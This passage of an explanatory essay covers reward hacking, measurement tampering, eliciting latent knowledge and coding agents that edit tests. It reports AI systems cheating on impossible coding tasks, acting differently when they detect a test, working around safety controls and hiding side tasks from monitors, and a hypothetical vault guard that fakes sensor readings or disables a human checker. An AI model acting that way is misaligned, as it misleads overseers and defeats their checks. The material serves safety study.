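The formula can therefore certify the good policy with no information about carbon monoxide except the correlation, but it gives no useful assurance about the bad policy.

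The designer can also train the controller to maximise the right-hand side of the formula. In the heater example, the best policy by that measure shuts the vent on 3.5% of nights, three and a half times as often as the residents did, and opens it on the rest. Illness still falls from 6.5 to 3.7 per 1,000 nights. The guarantee concerns the average, so a rare and dangerous action can become more common while the average improves.

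The effect of the penalty also depends on what it measures. Chatbot developers commonly penalise changes in which action is chosen in a given situation. For insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this left the patient slightly worse off than with the conventional controller, with a risk score of 73,400 at best. In their illustration, a controller gives slightly less insulin than usual at each of 288 decisions a day, and the shortfalls add up until glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in how often each situation occurs captures that drift, and it lowered the risk score to 47,600. They also proved that no penalty in a very broad class based only on the choice of action can guarantee an improvement.

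The theorem affects the choice of sensors in two ways. Estimating r requires measuring the true harm for a while under ordinary behaviour, perhaps with an expensive instrument that the finished machine won't carry. The readings must also show the situations that matter, or the penalty will miss departures from ordinary behaviour, much as the wax robot's colour camera missed the heat.

### Remedies and how each can fail

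| Remedy | Applied to the heater | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit departures from known behaviour | Stay close to the residents' habits | The habits may be poor, and rare dangers can become more common |
| Use several proxies | Add a carbon monoxide sensor and count the worse of the two scores | All the sensors may miss the same harm |
| Impose a hard constraint | Bolt the vent open | It covers only the hazards that someone listed |
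| Penalise unmeasured change | Discourage any change to the air in the room | Something must detect the change, and some changes are useful |

**Limits on departure** have the best experimental support, but the earlier table makes them look more effective than they would be in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths for each penalty and reported the one that did best on the true objective, but a designer outside a simulation can't calculate that objective. In the traffic simulation, a quarter of the best strength gave a loss of 54, almost as bad as no penalty. Five times the best strength gave a loss of 1.85, still better than the known behaviour's 2.28. A designer who is unsure what strength to use should therefore choose a strong penalty.

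Limiting how far a controller can move from its starting policy also relies on that policy behaving well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the same three simulations with weaker starting policies, such as one that imitated a few expert demonstrations. Staying close to these worked poorly. The paper proposes repairing the proxy instead. A judge compares a run by the trained controller with a run by the starting policy and picks the better one. A second network uses these choices to learn a correction to the reward, mainly lowering it where the proxy set it too high, and the controller is then trained again.

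Over several rounds, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, even when the starting policy was random. The judge was a program that used the true objective with some random error, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could judge 20 days of glucose readings as well. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse again. The repair had corrected the mistakes that came up in judging, and further search apparently found others.

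Using several proxies helps when they fail in different circumstances. A second thermometer, however accurate, would not have protected the residents from carbon monoxide. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and applies robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within a set of possible reward formulas. This avoids relying on a single formula, but someone still has to choose a set that includes the true one.

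**Hard constraints** are the most dependable remedy when a physical barrier removes the dangerous option, as with the bolted vent. A constraint on a reading is weaker, because a controller trained to save money tends to settle at the limit. Suppose an insulin controller minimises spending while keeping glucose at or below 180 mg/dL. If lower glucose takes more insulin, the controller will hold the reading near 180 all day, a level patients used to reach only occasionally. If the monitor reads 15 mg/dL too low, the true level will be about 195. A safety filter like the wax robot's is also a constraint on readings, so it can miss whatever its sensors miss. Laidlaw and colleagues object that specifying the right constraints can be as hard as specifying the right reward.

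**Penalties for unmeasured change** are meant to protect attributes that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They add that this is difficult because the robot would have to protect a large and unknown set of things. If no sensor detects a change, the robot can't calculate a penalty for it. Penalising all detectable change also discourages useful work. An insulin controller has to change the patient's body, so the penalty would need to separate the intended effects from the others.

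Designers can also judge the controller by real measures of the task, recorded separately from its reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for providing coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A separate record of the battery level would reveal the problem even as the reward rises. That record has to stay out of the reward to remain an independent check, because it becomes another proxy once the controller trains on it.

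## Systems that change the measurement instead of the outcome

The simulated insulin controller harmed its patient while its glucose monitor worked normally. A system can also raise its score by measurement tampering, which means changing the monitor's readings without producing the outcome they are meant to show.

### Two paths from an action to a reading

An action can reach a reading through the outcome or directly:

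action → outcome → reading

action → reading

A heating controller can raise a thermometer's reading by warming the room or by blowing hot air directly at the thermometer. The drivers who hung weights on their steering wheels also acted directly on the sensor, because the weight produced torque without anyone having to watch the road. Some direct effects are harmless, such as wiping a camera's lens, which makes the picture more accurate.

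Let A be the action, Y the outcome and M the reading. If there is no direct path, then:

P(M | Y, A) = P(M | Y)

This means that for a given outcome, the sensor's error rate is the same whatever the system does. An engineer who measures the error rate on a test bench and relies on it in service is making that domain assumption. Tampering breaks it, because the error rate then depends on the action the system chose. (Prentice's first condition for a surrogate has the same form with the marker and the outcome exchanged.)

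### What extra sensors can and cannot do

Suppose that a thief has taken a diamond, and that each camera in the room has a 1% chance of showing it anyway. If the cameras fail independently, the chance that three of them all show it is one in a million. Now suppose that in 0.5% of thefts, the system running the building alters every camera at once. With n cameras, the chance that all of them show the missing diamond is:

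0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01ⁿ

This is about 1.5% with one camera and 0.51% with two, and it never falls below 0.5% however many cameras the owner installs.

A system that searches for good readings makes the problem worse. Suppose that out of a million possible plans, 100 protect the diamond and 300 lose it but tamper with the cameras so that every camera still shows it. A plan picked at random would almost never tamper, but a planner that picks at random from the 400 plans in which every camera shows the diamond would tamper three times out of four.

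Extra sensors do help if they expose some of those 300 plans or if tampering only partly succeeds. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) that if a system alters only one of two cameras, the footage will be inconsistent. Extra sensors stop helping when a system can alter all of them consistently.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a thought experiment about such a system. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. It works in three steps:

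1. A learned predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

The people can't follow the more complicated action sequences, so they judge by the video. If the search finds a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or interferes with the camera, the video still shows a diamond and they approve it.

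Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Extra sensors may stop working against a system that is capable enough at planning, and the owner would need more and more of them to protect the diamond from the AI system guarding it. Sending a person to check on the diamond only adds one more sensor. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate the visitor and write their report itself.

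An alternative is to use information the predictor has already computed. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a swap, its calculations must reflect the swap in some form. The diamond's location is a latent variable, meaning that the people watching can't observe it directly, but the information may be available inside the predictor. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report such information honestly.

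### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and they can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard cases.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into an answer about the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

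| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Swap that no person would notice | Diamond | No | Yes |

If training contains only cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so the training answers can't distinguish them, just as readings can't distinguish two histories that produce the same readings.

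Predictable labeling mistakes make the human simulator score higher than the direct translator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a simulator that copies their mistakes matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990.

Better training data would help up to a point. A person could secretly stage a theft that other people would miss, then label it correctly. Suppose the vault has a hundred weaknesses a person might think of, and an observer usually considers only a few. A reporter that imitates this observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would get every label right and still miss tampering that no person could understand.

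Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator outputs "yes" whenever the video looks good. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter varies its answers by choosing at random among the possibilities consistent with the video, without becoming more honest.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail, because they want methods that will still work for systems much more capable than people, where a failure might come with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often training would produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

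### Detecting tampering in four datasets

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based an experiment on the vault example. They built four text datasets in which several readings usually show whether something happened, but are sometimes all wrong in the same way. A case where every reading is good is a "real positive" if the outcome is also good and a "fake positive" if it is not.

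Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simple cases in which the readings are always right, and a wider untrusted part. A detection method has access to the readings from both parts but not to the true outcomes in the untrusted part. Among the untrusted training cases in the diamond dataset, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake ones, so unanimous positive readings were wrong one time in five.

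Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the readings. They scored these predictions by the chance that the model ranks a case with all good readings above a case with at least one bad reading, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared detection methods using the same kind of score, the chance that a method ranks a real positive above a fake one.

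| Dataset | Readings | Score for predicting the readings | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs that may remove a diamond from a vault | Three checks of the vault's contents | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat simple training |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 0.91 | Best method beat simple training but was far from perfect |
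| Texts with instructions for changing them | Three properties of the changed text | 0.75 | Best method beat simple training but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Computer functions with 5 to 10 tests | The test results | 0.80 | No method clearly beat simple training |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the four methods came to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, where the ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true outcomes. They came close according to its summary table, but not according to its results section.

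The methods mostly used probes, small classifiers that take the language model's internal numbers as input. The probe that did best on the stories and the altered texts learned to separate trusted cases from cases whose readings contradicted each other. It assumed that the model represents successful tampering much like failed tampering, even when the final readings all agree. A second probe looked for cases that seemed unlike the trusted ones. A third method removed the information about whether all the readings were good, then looked for what else distinguished good outcomes in trusted cases. A fourth left out some of the untrusted data when training the model to give its overall verdict.

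The method based on contradictory readings works only if failed tampering leaves evidence. In the text and function datasets, readings can disagree without any tampering. For example, a function with an ordinary mistake may pass seven tests and fail one. Nothing in the function dataset alters the tests, so a wrong function that passes them all shows that the tests are incomplete.

Roger and colleagues raise the further difficulty that someone other than the AI may try to tamper with the cameras. An AI's successful plan to protect the cameras from a thief can look much like a plan to interfere with them, because if either plan had failed, there would have been signs of tampering.

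All this tampering came from fixed examples, and no system was learning to avoid the detectors. A system trained against a detector could learn to produce the cases the detector misses, so success on these datasets is weak evidence that a detector would work against such a system.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Christiano and colleagues argued informally that a model's good answers in training don't guarantee that it is honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized and proved a version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

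They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most likely answer according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who repeats a rare mistake by a linesman who is right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful. A system with enough information and a good enough model of the world is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers seems a sensible way to train for honesty.

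The theorem has five premises:

1. **Shared terms.** The developers and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, so each question has a clear meaning.
2. **Reward through an evaluator.** The training score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator may be a person or a program.
3. **Perfect feedback.** The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
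4. **A limit somewhere.** The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other situation.
5. **Indifference.** As far as the developers know, training could produce any system that earns the highest possible score in the training situations.

Training may therefore produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. This works the same way as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

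The proof compares two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe". By premise 3, the same answers satisfy both goals throughout training. A system that always pursues the second goal therefore earns the highest possible training score, and by premise 5, training could produce such a system. In the situation from premise 4, it gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though the right one follows from its own model of the world.

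For example, an engineer might label pieces of software as correct or faulty and get every label right. A system that learns to detect faults and one that learns to predict the engineer's opinion would both match all the labels. They would differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which are the ones the engineer most needs help finding.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system with the highest possible score is dishonest, because copying the mistakes scores higher than answering honestly. The proof applies only when the system's answer affects nothing but its score. Unpredictable mistakes may do less damage, because a system that can't predict them may still score highest by answering honestly.

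### How much the theorem rules out

According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest system "with certainty". The theorem would hold whether training produced an evaluation simulator in half of all runs or in one run out of a billion, so it doesn't show that such strategies usually fail.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5. Training may still favour one of two systems that get the same score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. If answering honestly is simpler than simulating an evaluator, training might usually find the honest system. To guarantee this, developers would have to show that it holds for the system they are building, which nobody knows how to do.

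Developers can also try to make premise 4 false by giving the evaluator better instruments. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about. The sensor limits described earlier would apply to the evaluator too.

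Testing a finished system more widely removes premise 4 only if the tests cover every situation in which the evaluator could be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Current attempts

Harris and colleagues tried to improve generalisation by telling a language model how reliable its feedback was. The model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. They deliberately used a flawed reward, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes gave a higher reward than correcting it. Each training prompt said how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a description the model had never seen in training.

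On average, false agreement fell from 47.9% with ordinary training to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the model learned to follow the description well in only six of the nine training runs. In the other three, it agreed about as often as the original model, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. The researchers could also check every answer in this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on questions that nobody can check.

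The theorem does not cover methods that examine a model's internals, because such methods can distinguish between two systems that give the same answers. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal states helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. The probes in the 2023 benchmark also used internal states, with mixed results.

Anthropic has used such methods to audit recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and that this affected what it did. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

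A model that behaves differently in tests is a practical example of the problem in premise 4, because it may not behave as well elsewhere. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Detecting test awareness inside the model is therefore only a first step towards measuring its effect.

An internal reading also depends on the domain assumption that a given pattern in the network means what researchers think it means. If developers include the reading in the training score, training may directly change the pattern, and therefore the reading, without making the answers more honest.

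### Coding agents that change the tests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs software to complete a task. Tests measure whether the software works by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by changing them instead of correcting the program.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, distinguishes changing the tests from writing a program that works only on the tests the agent can see. The second is reward hacking that leaves the tests unchanged. Real cases can be hard to classify. One of the study's examples of test tampering is an agent that added a file to a project's tests. The wording of its instruction, "DON'T have to modify", does not clearly forbid changing the tests, and adding a test can be useful.

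Coding agents often edit tests, usually for good reasons. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 81.5% of the agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, included an edit to a test file. The added tests caught 73.2% of the faults that researchers planted in the code the task required. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that agents changed a test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes for slow software. Of the fixes that changed tests, 56% added test cases and 25% modified existing ones. A rule that treated every test edit as tampering would therefore reject many legitimate changes.

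*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this difficulty by giving agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is a false acceptance. The agents can read and edit the tests but have instructions not to change them. To check that the tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the tests on the known correct solutions and on an empty submission, and removed any software-repair task that either one passed.

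Anthropic has used impossible coding problems to test its own models. Anthropic (2026) published a safety report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that report, gives these rates of cheating:

| Model | No added instruction | With an instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The instruction reduced cheating by about half in the newer model and by a sixth in the older one. These rates don't show how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The summary also doesn't separate altered tests from other kinds of cheating. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts per condition. With samples that small, the two models' rates without the instruction would differ by only three attempts.

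OpenAI reported in its safety document for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more than the earlier GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, cheating also prevented testers from measuring the model's abilities. A benchmark score is also a reading, and it stops measuring skill if the model can get the score without doing the task.

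Developers can prevent an agent from passing by editing the tests if they grade its program with a separate set that it can't see or change. The agent can still update the project's own tests when the software needs it. FrontierCode, a benchmark that Digital Applied (2026) describes, combines held-out tests with checks on code quality. Hidden tests can still miss a fault in the program.

Companies rely on monitoring to learn how models behave outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic also found rare cases of the model working around safety controls when it monitored use inside the company. These and a few related incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task.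 But Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the true rate could be higher than the monitoring shows.
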